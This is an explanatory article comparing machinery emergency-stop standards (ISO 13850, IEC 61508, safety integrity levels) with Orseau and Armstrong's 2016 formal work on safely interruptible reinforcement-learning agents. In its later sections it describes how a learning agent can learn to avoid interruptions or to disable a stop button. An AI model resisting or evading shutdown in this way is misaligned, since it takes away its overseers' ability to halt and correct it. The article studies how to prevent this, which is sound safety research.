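# Safe interruptibility compared with emergency-stop requirements in machinery and functional safety standards

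## What are an emergency stop and a safely interruptible agent?

An emergency stop is a function that lets one person halt a machine with one action, whatever the machine's controls are doing at the time. A familiar example is the large red button on a lathe, conveyor or escalator. Safe interruptibility is a property of a computer program that learns by trial and error. People can interrupt a safely interruptible program repeatedly, and it still learns to act as if no one will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong defined the property formally in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) and proved that some learning programs have it.

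Emergency stops and safe interruptibility both concern a machine that is doing something harmful and a person who wants it to stop. An engineer designing an emergency stop has to make sure that the machine halts. Orseau and Armstrong assume that a learning machine will halt, and ask what it learns from being stopped.

### The stop on an ordinary machine

In its guide to the Machinery Directive, the EU law on the safety of new machines, the European Commission describes the usual emergency stop as a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background, designed this way because a split second may matter in an emergency. A pedal or bar may be better where a machine might trap both of the operator's hands, and a wire or rope along a conveyor can replace a row of buttons.

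*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook from a German institute for occupational safety, describes a very simple emergency-stop circuit that involves no computer. The motor draws its power through a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The emergency button sits in the line that feeds the electromagnet, so pressing the button cuts the magnet's current, the contactor opens and the motor loses power. The ordinary start and stop buttons sit on the same line, so pressing "start" does nothing while the emergency button is pressed in.

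Engineers wire an emergency stop so that the machine runs only while current flows through the button. Dahlen explains in *What are the attributes of an emergency stop pushbutton?* that a broken wire therefore stops the machine, just as pressing the button does. If the contacts instead closed only when the button was pressed, a broken wire would be indistinguishable from an unpressed button, and nobody would discover the fault until they needed the stop.

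Hauke and colleagues point out that the simple circuit cannot detect its own faults and depends on the reliability of its parts. If the contactor sticks shut, pressing the button does not stop the machine. Many installations therefore add a safety relay, a small unit that monitors the button's wiring and shuts the machine down when it finds a fault. Dahlen notes that this relay is typically hard-wired and separate from the programmable controller that runs the machine day to day, which keeps the stop largely independent of software.

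ABB, a maker of motor drives, describes the whole sequence for such a circuit in a 2014 technical note. When the operator presses the button, the safety relay detects the signal and opens its contacts, which opens the main contactor, and the motor coasts to a standstill. To restart the machine, someone has to pull the button back out, press a separate reset button to close the relay and the contactor, and then give a start command. The button latches when pressed, so the stop holds after the operator lets go. Releasing the latch must permit a restart but not cause one, since a person may still be reaching into the machine.

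The designer of an emergency stop aims for a safe state, a condition in which the machine's hazard is under control. This is often but not always standstill. Cutting the power at once can be wrong, because some machines need power to brake and others need it after they have stopped, for instance to hold up a part that would otherwise fall. Some machines need no emergency stop, because stopping faster would not reduce the risk.

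The European Commission also stresses that an emergency stop is a back-up to guards and other protective devices and cannot replace them. People should seldom need it. Hauke and colleagues assume twelve presses of the emergency button a year when they calculate the reliability of their example circuit.

Apart from the latch, nothing in this chain records the stop. Stopping a conveyor a thousand times would wear the contacts but would not change how the conveyor runs after it is restarted.

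### Machines that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of building machines that learn from the results of their actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, uses terms shared by nearly everyone working on the subject. The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step, the agent observes something about the environment, takes an action, and then receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how good or bad the immediate result was. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to find out by trying.

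The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be as simple as a table with one action for each situation, or it can involve a long calculation. The agent learns by changing its policy so that it receives more reward over time.

Reward is immediate, and an agent that considered only the next reward would do badly at most tasks. *Value* also accounts for later rewards. It is the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onwards if it follows a given policy. A robot gets no reward for crossing an empty yard, but if there is highly rewarded work on the far side, being halfway across has a high value.

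Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. This is called *discounting*, and it multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below one for each step of delay. With a factor of one half, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2. With a factor of 0.9, the total is 10, and the agent gives later rewards much more weight. Orseau and Armstrong assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant discount factor.

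An agent of this kind learns from whatever happens to it, including events that nobody intended as feedback. If an action tends to lead to situations where the reward stops, such as being switched off, the agent lowers the value it assigns to that action, even when nothing was wrong with the action itself.

### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong use a warehouse robot to illustrate the problem. It can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more to its designers, so they set the reward at 1 for carrying a box and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time in this country, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person has to quickly shut it down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward.

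Trying to carry a box now earns the robot an average reward of 0.5, even before counting the unrewarded step of going outside. Sorting earns 0.6 every time, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

Each time a person gave the stop command, the robot halted and came in out of the rain undamaged. An inspector who tested the button would find no fault. But the shutdowns became part of what the robot learned about its job, and it now neglects the work its designers cared about most.

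Measured by reward, the robot has made no mistake, because sorting does bring in more reward if people are going to keep interrupting it outdoors. Orseau and Armstrong concede that this sort of adaptation looks desirable in a reward-seeking agent, and that it is also the source of the problem. The designers regard the shutdown as something outside the task, but in the robot's stream of observations and rewards it looks like any other feature of the world, such as a locked door.

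Staying indoors is a mild outcome. The paper is motivated by a more serious case, in which an agent expects reward from a course of action, learns that people tend to interrupt it, and so learns to prevent them, for example by disabling the red button. An agent might also learn to cause interruptions if they happened to increase its reward.

Deleting the rainy days from the robot's memory does not help either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing the interrupted episodes from the training data, or otherwise adjusting the examples, is likely to introduce its own bias. In outline, they propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, imposed by people from outside, and then using learning methods whose results do not depend on that behaviour.

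When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, announced the paper, it said that the agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, whatever interruptions it has already experienced. MIRI presented the work as part of a larger problem, *corrigibility*. A corrigible agent helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it, and does not resist them. Earlier corrigibility research had looked for agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals, while Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that are indifferent to people overriding their moment-to-moment actions.

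Engineers already specify what a stop must do, including that releasing the button must not restart the machine. The warehouse example raises the question of whether they could also require that the machine not learn from being stopped, and word the requirement so that an assessor could check it. A button that cuts the current to a motor resembles a signal that overrides a learning program only up to a point, and it matters where the resemblance ends, especially for agents that can plan ahead.

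### Who writes the standards, and where the two texts come from

Two international bodies, which collaborate closely, write most of the relevant standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic matters. Their standards are not laws. In the EU, however, a machine that follows a European standard listed for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which gives manufacturers a strong incentive to comply.

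ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard on emergency stops that engineers know by its number, ISO 13850, explains how the machinery standards fit together:

- Type-A standards give basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction, is the main one.
- Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety, such as noise or safety distances (type B1), or with one kind of safeguard, such as guards or two-hand controls (type B2). ISO 13850 is a type-B2 standard.
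- Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, woodworking machines for example.

When a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. The committee writing the type-C standard for a class of machine can therefore depart from the general rules on emergency stops if those machines need different rules.

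IEC 61508, which is somewhat separate from this scheme, is the general standard for *functional safety*, the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in many industries. Other standards adapt it to particular sectors, as IEC 62061 does for machinery.

The normative text of a standard contains its requirements, which in English use the word "shall". Informative text, such as a note or an example, helps the reader understand a requirement but adds none. Under one clause of ISO 13850, for example, hazardous movements shall stop "in an appropriate manner". A note beneath it lists a well-chosen rate of deceleration and a predetermined shutdown sequence as things the phrase can include. Because the note is informative, a machine can only fail to comply with the clause. Asking whether safe interruptibility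 could have been a requirement therefore means asking whether it could have appeared in normative text.

The third and current edition of ISO 13850 is dated 1 October 2015 and replaced the 2006 edition. ISO/TC 199, the ISO committee on the safety of machinery, prepared the standard. ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

Laurent Orseau, then at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, then at both the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and MIRI, wrote *Safely interruptible agents* (2016). The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper on 6 May 2016 and published it on 25 June, at its meeting in Jersey City.

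The two texts appeared less than nine months apart, but they come from communities that had little to do with each other. The paper's red button comes from the factory floor, but the paper cites no machinery standards, only work on machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. ISO 13850 lists seven other standards as indispensable for its application. These cover hydraulics, pneumatics, electrical equipment, risk assessment and control systems, and none is about machines that learn.

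## What must an emergency stop do, and how is that shown?

Clauses 4.1.1.1 to 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 set out what an emergency stop must do. An assessor can check much of this by pressing the button and watching the machine. But the requirement that the stop be available at all times needs other evidence, because a button that works today may fail next year. Engineers gather that evidence under IEC 61508 and the machinery standards that share its approach.

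### The six clauses

ISO distinguishes the emergency stop *function* from the emergency stop *device*, which is the button, pedal or rope that a person operates. Most of the requirements concern the function, so they apply whether the button cuts the current to a contactor or signals a safety computer.

Under clause 4.1.1.1, a single human action must be enough to start the emergency stop function, so a design that makes the operator unlock a screen and then confirm a command would not comply. A switch that halts the machine automatically when someone opens a guard is not an emergency stop, because no person has decided to stop the machine. An emergency may arise from human behaviour or an unexpected event, even when every part of the machine is working normally. Under ISO's definition, an emergency stop may protect the machine or the work in progress as well as people.

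Under clause 4.1.1.2, the stop must be available and operational at all times, and it must override all other functions and operations in every operating mode. A machine with separate modes for production, setting up and cleaning therefore needs a stop that works in all three. The one limit on the override is that it must not impair other protective functions. ISO gives the release of trapped people and fire suppression as examples.

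Under the same clause, the stop must hold after the press, and no start command may have any effect on the halted operations until someone deliberately resets the stop at the device. The reset must not start the machine. The manufacturer's instructions must also tell people to inspect the machine before they reset the stop. According to a note, an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. A technician who climbs inside to make a repair needs stronger protection, such as a locked power switch, because anyone passing could release the button.

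Clause 4.1.1.3 makes the stop's back-up role a requirement: designers may not use it in place of guards or other safety functions.

Two further clauses deal with harm that the stop itself might do. Under 4.1.1.4 it must not make other safety functions less effective, and ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment may therefore have to keep running. For example, if the stop cut power to a magnetic chuck that was still spinning, the workpiece it holds could fly off. Under 4.1.1.5 hazardous movements must stop without creating additional hazards or needing any further intervention after the operator presses the stop. On some machines the function may also reverse a movement or limit it.

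Clause 4.1.1.6 requires a design in which the decision to press the emergency stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should not have to wonder whether the button will also drop a load from a crane. The designer has to consider that in advance. To check this clause, an assessor has to work through what the stop would do in each state the machine can be in, because a single press tests only one of them.

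### How much one button stops

A large installation may have dozens of emergency-stop buttons, and a person has to know what each one will halt. ISO uses the term *span of control* for the section of machinery that a device stops. The default span is the whole machine. ISO allows smaller spans where, for example, halting all the linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A span can also cover a group of machines, and spans may overlap.

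When designers divide a line in this way, they have to consider its physical layout, how much of it a person can see from the button, and whether people there could recognise a hazard by sight, noise or smell. They also have to consider who is likely to be exposed and what hazards lie next to the section. Each span must be clearly defined and identifiable, and people must be able to tell readily which hazard each button is for. Otherwise, a person might press the nearest button and the dangerous part would keep moving, which would defeat the purpose of clause 4.1.1.6.

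### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives them in plain terms:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators (its motors, for instance) immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then cuts it.
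- Category 2 makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop may use only category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. The circuit in ABB's note is category 0, since the contactor opens and the motor coasts to a standstill. Havtil (2025), Norway's offshore safety regulator, summarises IEC 60204-1 as requiring dangerous movements to stop as quickly as practicable without creating further danger. Category 1 is therefore the better choice for a heavy flywheel that would coast for minutes without power but stop in seconds if the motor braked it. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the controls could restart the machine while someone is reaching into it.

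### Has ISO revised the standard?

ISO confirmed the 2015 edition without changes on 10 December 2020. Another review began in October 2025 and had reached its closing stage by June 2026. At that time, ISO listed a project for a new edition of ISO 12100 but none for this standard. A separate standard, IEC 60947-5-5, covers the button. IEC (2026) revised it, updating the test methods and reorganising the clauses.

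### From a working button to a reliable one

IEC 61508 addresses aspects of an emergency stop that cannot be tested by pressing the button. IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) gives emergency stopping systems for machinery as an example of the systems covered. The current version is the second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010).

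In the standard, the *equipment under control* is the machine or plant that presents the hazard. Its control system makes it run as its users want. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter for engineering students in Norway, stresses that the equipment under control does not include the safety systems, because engineers add those after assessing the hazards. On a conveyor line, the conveyor is the equipment under control, the programmable controller that sets its speed is the control system, and the emergency button, relay and contactor make up a safety-related system.

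A safety-related system carries out one or more *safety functions*. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of a technical report by ISO and the IEC, reproduces the definition from IEC 61508. A safety function is intended to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Engineers must therefore name the event before they can specify the function.

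The IEC guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis identifies the safety function, which is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second if anyone lifts the cover more than 5 mm. A risk assessment then determines how dependable that function must be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. The example requires safety integrity level 2, on a scale from 1 to 4. The six clauses of ISO 13850 are requirements for the function of an emergency stop, and give no figure for how often it may fail.

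#### Two ways to fail

*Random* hardware failures happen when parts wear out and break at unpredictable times, as when a contactor sticks shut. Engineers can still estimate how often contactors stick from records of many similar ones.

A *systematic* failure has a definite cause in how people specified, designed, built or operated the system. Suppose a programmer forgets to make the stop signal work in cleaning mode. Every machine running that program then has the fault, and the stop fails whenever someone needs it during cleaning. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or some similar factor removes the fault, so replacing parts does not help.

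According to Lundteigen, safety systems before the 1980s used simple electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted they were fit for safety work, partly because a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it. The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998, after industry worked together to find safe ways of using the new technology. As software took over more safety functions, attention shifted from random failures to systematic ones.

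#### The lifecycle

People can introduce a systematic fault at any stage of a safety system's life, so IEC 61508 covers all of it, divided into sixteen phases. Engineers begin by defining the equipment, analysing its hazards and allocating safety requirements to particular systems. They then plan, build and install those systems, and check on site that the whole arrangement controls the risk. Operation and maintenance follow, lasting ten to thirty years or sometimes more, according to Lundteigen. The last phase is decommissioning.

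During operation, the owner records failures and recalculates reliability. If the results are worse than expected, the owner replaces parts or tests more often. Anyone who wants to modify the system must return to the appropriate earlier phase and work forward again. This requirement depends on people knowing when they are modifying the system, which is less obvious when a controller keeps learning.

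#### Independence from the control system

The IEC allows the ordinary control system to carry out a safety function without separate hardware, but the control system then becomes safety-related and has to meet the standard. If one system carries out several safety functions, the whole system must meet the requirements for the most demanding one, unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

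Separation is therefore often cheaper as well as safer. A manufacturer that puts the emergency stop in a separate relay does not have to develop thousands of lines of production software to the same standard as the stop. A separate stop can also still work when the control system malfunctions, which is one of the situations an emergency stop is for.

### The four safety integrity levels

A *safety integrity level*, or SIL, is a grade for a single safety function. Each level has a band for how rarely the function may fail dangerously. If the function is needed less than once a year on average, engineers use the average probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed once a year or more, or runs continuously, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the following bands, which include their lower limits but not their upper limits.

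| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band, fails about once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event is 200 times rarer than it would be without protection. The IEC sets the bottom of the SIL 4 bands as the lowest target failure rate or probability for a single system, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

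Machine builders usually work with one of two standards written for their sector, and Lundteigen explains that they may choose either. IEC 62061 uses SILs and follows IEC 61508 closely. ISO 13849-1 is older and more widely established, and grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a to e. Both start from a risk assessment, set a required level for each safety function and combine a failure rate with requirements on design. IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable subsystems to IEC 61508, so a builder might buy a safety controller developed under IEC 61508 and use IEC 62061 to fit it into a machine.

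### A worked example

A single-channel emergency stop has one path from button to motor and no backup. The simple contactor circuit described by Hauke and colleagues is an example. An undetected dangerous failure is a fault that disables the stop without anyone noticing, such as a contactor that has stuck shut. At an assumed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, such a failure would occur about once in 570 years.

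A technician tests the stop once a year, which is every 8,760 hours, and repairs any fault. Just after the test, the probability that the stop is out of action is zero. It then climbs in an almost straight line, and just before the next test it reaches 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760, or about 1.75 × 10⁻³. An emergency could come at any point in the year, so the figure that matters is the average, which is half of the maximum:

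2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

The stop would fail about once in 1,140 emergencies, which is within the SIL 3 band. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, a test that finds every fault and repairs that take no time.

The result depends heavily on the test interval, even when the button, wire and contactor stay the same. Testing every two years doubles the average to about 1.75 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing monthly lowers it to about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, in the SIL 4 band.

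How often people press the button also matters. The twelve presses a year that Hauke and colleagues assumed are too many for the first column of the table, so the second applies, and there the single channel's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour falls in the SIL 2 band. If emergencies are rare, the yearly test will often find a stuck contactor before anyone needs the stop. If people press the button every month, someone will almost certainly press it before the next test, so nearly every dangerous fault leads to a failed stop.

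### Why the number does not earn SIL 3

Even for a button that people press less than once a year, 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ meets only one of the conditions for SIL 3. IEC 61508 also requires the architecture to have a minimum *hardware fault tolerance*, the number of faults that a system can have and still do its job. The minimum depends on the SIL, how complex the devices are and how well their performance is documented. The single channel has a tolerance of zero, since one stuck contactor stops it from cutting the power. With two contactors in series, either can cut the power if the other sticks.

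Engineers can also design the circuit so that faults tend to stop the machine, as a broken wire does in an ordinary emergency-stop circuit. The IEC does not explicitly use this "fail safe" idea in the standard, but it accepts such designs if they meet the relevant clauses.

Systematic failures are the larger gap. The program that ignores the stop signal in cleaning mode would leave the calculated 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ unchanged, because the calculation covers only random hardware faults. The IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It therefore requires particular methods for specifying, designing, programming and testing a safety system, with stricter requirements at higher SILs. A manufacturer that has met all the requirements may claim to have reached the target failure rate. The standard uses the term *systematic capability* for the confidence that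 an element of the system meets the systematic requirements of a given SIL.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will distinguish more clearly between the SIL a safety function requires and the systematic capability its designers have achieved, according to a summary of changes in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). Voting on the edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

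The calculation also leaves out the person who has to notice the danger and reach the button. A contactor's failure rate does not include the chance that the operator was looking away. The IEC counts critical human actions as part of a safety-related system, but the 2010 edition of its standard does not treat human factors in detail.

To conform to IEC 61508, a manufacturer must demonstrate that it has satisfied every relevant requirement, and its assessors must have a minimum degree of independence. The IEC does not certify products itself, and manufacturers usually go to outside companies such as exida or the members of the TÜV group. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, which for an emergency stop runs from the button through the safety relay to the contactor that cuts the power. A certificate for the relay alone therefore does not establish the SIL of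 the emergency stop.

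## What does the 2016 definition say, and what was proved about it?

A safety integrity level grades how reliably a stop works when someone needs it. Safe interruptibility concerns what happens when a learning machine resumes operation after a stop. Orseau and Armstrong first described how people can interrupt a learning agent, then defined what the agent must eventually learn despite the interruptions.

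### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe an arrangement for interrupting an agent with three components:

- The *initiation function*, I, takes the agent's history (everything it has observed and done so far) and returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether to interrupt it now. It might return 1 when the robot's sensors detect the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
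- The *probability bound*, θ, is a number from 0 to 1 that can change from step to step. An interruption takes effect with probability θ × I.
- The *interruption policy*, πᴵᴺᵀ, is the behaviour that replaces the agent's own during an interruption, such as standing still or stepping back from the cliff.

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) interpret I as the state of a stop button, equal to 1 when someone has pushed it and 0 otherwise.

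The agent's own policy, π, is the *base policy*. Combining it with the scheme gives the *interruptible policy*, INTθ(π), which is what the agent actually follows. After a history h, the interruptible policy takes an action a with probability

INTθ(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

If an operator has pressed the button (I = 1), θ is 0.9, and the interruption policy is to stand still, the robot stands still with probability 0.9 and follows its base policy with probability 0.1. Each step has a new random draw, so a long halt is a series of one-step interruptions.

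Orseau and Armstrong keep θ below 1 so that an agent learning by trial and error can still explore, although a machinery assessor would call a button that works nine times in ten defective. If people always halt a robot at a certain doorway, it never finds out what is on the other side, and it cannot learn the best policy if that policy goes through the doorway. A θ below 1 lets it through occasionally. Orseau and Armstrong also require θ to rise towards 1 over time, so that nearly every signal eventually takes effect.

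### Why the interruption is part of the agent

I and θ determine what happens once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it, so Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent rather than the environment.

The warehouse robot then records a shutdown in the rain as its own action rather than as something the outside world did to it. Its record shows that it went outdoors and then took the action "shut down", which earned nothing, and that carrying a box earns 1 whenever the robot does it. Shutting down looks like a poor action that the robot happened to take, and some learning methods disregard poor actions when they estimate the value of going outdoors.

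Orseau and Armstrong say that this idea solves half of the problem. The other half is finding out which learning methods have the right property.

Armstrong had tried a different approach in 2015, automatically giving the agent a compensatory reward to cancel the bias from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong warn against deleting interrupted episodes, citing a worked example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent chooses between two actions, a and b. With a discount factor of 0.5, b is worth 0.25 and a is worth about 0.17, so b is better. Action a sometimes leads to a good outcome and sometimes to a place where people interrupt the agent. If the designers delete every episode that includes an interruption, only the good outcomes of a remain in the data. The agent's estimate for a then doubles to about 0.33, so it switches to a and people interrupt it more often.

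### What counts as learning to behave well

Most convergence results in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can try everything again and again. That assumption fails if a robot can drive off a cliff, and comparing the fallen robot with one that stayed on the road is then a poor way to judge what it has learned since. Orseau and Armstrong therefore use *asymptotic optimality*, a standard from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the same point in the same history.

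Let V(π, h) be the discounted reward an agent can expect if it follows the policy π from the history h onwards, and let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from there. The gap V*(h) − V(π, h) is what the agent loses by following π. With hₜ as the history up to step t, there are two versions of the standard:

- A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) tends to zero as t grows.
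- A policy is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over the first t steps tends to zero.

Both versions require this to happen with probability 1 in every environment in some chosen class. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as it makes them on a shrinking fraction of steps. Lattimore and Hutter warn that, under both versions, an agent that has led itself into a "hell" state with no way out counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

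Definition 6 of the 2016 paper applies this standard to an interrupted agent. A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, there is a sequence of values of θ that tends to 1 and for which

V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0, where INTθ(π) generates the history hₜ

This is the strong version, and the weak version again uses the average gap.

The formula involves two policies. The interruptible policy generates the history, so the agent learns from experience that includes interruptions. But the value is the base policy's, meaning the reward the agent would collect if nobody interrupted it after step t. A safely interruptible agent therefore comes to behave as would be best if it were never interrupted again.

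The Future of Humanity Institute used the example of a Mars rover to explain why a designer would want this. Engineers training the rover on Earth may shut it down and carry it back to the start whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to drive as if it might be interrupted there.

Because the definition covers every I and every πᴵᴺᵀ, it applies even when an operator interrupts at the worst possible moments and forces the agent to do something useless. But it only concerns behaviour in the limit, so an agent that has avoided interruptions for a million steps can still satisfy it if the habit eventually fades.

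### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong show how an agent can fail, using an environment with two states, s₁ and s₂, two actions, a and b, and a discount factor of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the value of taking an action once and then acting optimally, with no interruptions.

| State | Action | Immediate reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a (go to s₂) | 1 | 2 |
| s₁ | b (stay in s₁) | 0.9 | 1.9 |
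| s₂ | a | 1 | 2 |
| s₂ | b | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to take action a every time. It earns 1 at every step, which adds up to 2 with this discount factor. Taking action b once in s₁ earns 0.9 and then half of 2, or 1.9 in total.

Now suppose people interrupt the agent only in s₂, where they force it to take b, and θ is 0.5. An agent in s₁ that always tries to take a earns 1 at the first step. At the second step it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 on average and 0.25 after discounting. Even if nobody interrupts it after that, the remaining steps add only 0.5. The policy is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75.

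If the agent takes b in s₁ every time, it never reaches s₂ and nobody interrupts it. It earns 0.9 at every step, which adds up to 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore stay in s₁. Like the warehouse robot, it has learned to stay where people leave it alone, without disabling a button.

Raising θ makes avoidance more attractive. Taking action a every time is worth at most 2 − 0.5θ, which is below 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.4. Since the definition requires θ to approach 1, an agent of this kind will always end up in s₁.

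The first two results about safe interruptibility follow almost directly from the definition. By Theorem 7, the optimal policy for a known environment is safely interruptible in the strong sense, whatever the interruption scheme. Interruptions don't change a fixed policy, and this one is already optimal from any history, so the gap is always zero. Designers could use this result by training an agent without interruptions, freezing its policy and then adding the interruption button.

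Orseau and Armstrong call the policy that earns the most reward under interruptions *int-optimal*. In Theorem 8, they use the two-state environment to prove that this policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense. The int-optimal agent stays in s₁ with a value of 1.8, while the best policy from there is worth 2 without interruptions. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so the average gap never shrinks. In this environment, any safely interruptible agent must therefore earn less reward under interruptions than the int-optimal agent.

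### Q-learning and Sarsa

Freezing the policy does not help if the agent must keep adapting to a changing environment while people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong examine two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, for that case.

Both algorithms keep a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of each action in each state. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε it picks an action at random, in order to explore. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a new figure, the *target*:

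Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

The *learning rate*, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The two algorithms differ only in the target. If r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor, the targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Sarsa is an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns the value of the behaviour the agent is following. Q-learning is *off-policy* and learns the value of the best behaviour, even when the agent is following a different one.

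Suppose an agent in the two-state environment has learned the correct values in the table. It takes a in s₁, earns 1 and arrives in s₂, where an interruption forces it to take b. That action is worth 1, so Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Q-learning uses the best action in s₂, which is worth 2, so its target stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the forced action doesn't change its estimate for taking a in s₁.

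When nobody interrupts the agent, the two targets are the same. If θ is 0.5, Sarsa's targets are therefore 1.5 half the time and 2 the other half. Its estimate for a in s₁ falls from 2 towards the average, 1.75. The estimate for b in s₁ started at 1.9, so b soon has the higher estimate and the agent begins to stay where it is. The estimate for b then falls too, but only to 1.8.

El Mhamdi and colleagues express the difference as *neutrality*, a condition on the learning rule. A rule is neutral if its updates do not depend on θ, given the state, the action taken and the current estimates. Q-learning is neutral, but Sarsa is not because its update includes the next action, which θ affects.

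### What the proofs assume

Orseau and Armstrong prove their results about Q-learning and Sarsa under four conditions, which are common in proofs that such algorithms converge:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. Such an environment is called *communicating*, and it contains no cliffs.
- Rewards are bounded.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, so the agent can correct an initial error of any size.
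- The squares of the learning rates have a finite sum, so random fluctuations eventually die out.

A learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets the last two conditions, because the sum of the rates, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, while the sum of their squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays finite.

The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its base policy takes random actions less and less often. Interruptions make this harder, because an agent that people keep forcing to take one action cannot try the others. Orseau and Armstrong show that the agent still explores enough if ε and θ change slowly. At the nth visit to a state, they set ε to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

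To see why this works, consider an action that the agent would take only by exploring. At the nth visit, it explores with probability c/√n. Even if someone presses the button every time, the interruption fails to take effect with probability c′/√n. With m actions to choose from, the chance that it tries this particular one is at least

(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

These probabilities shrink, but their sum is infinite, like that of 1/n. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent will therefore take the action infinitely often. If θ approached 1 much faster, the sum could be finite, and the agent might try the action a few times and never again. A second schedule, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on the time t rather than on the number of visits to each state.

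Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 14). Most of the proof was already available, because earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, whatever behaviour produced the data. Interruptions change only the behaviour, so the estimates still converge. As ε shrinks, the base policy increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate and therefore becomes optimal.

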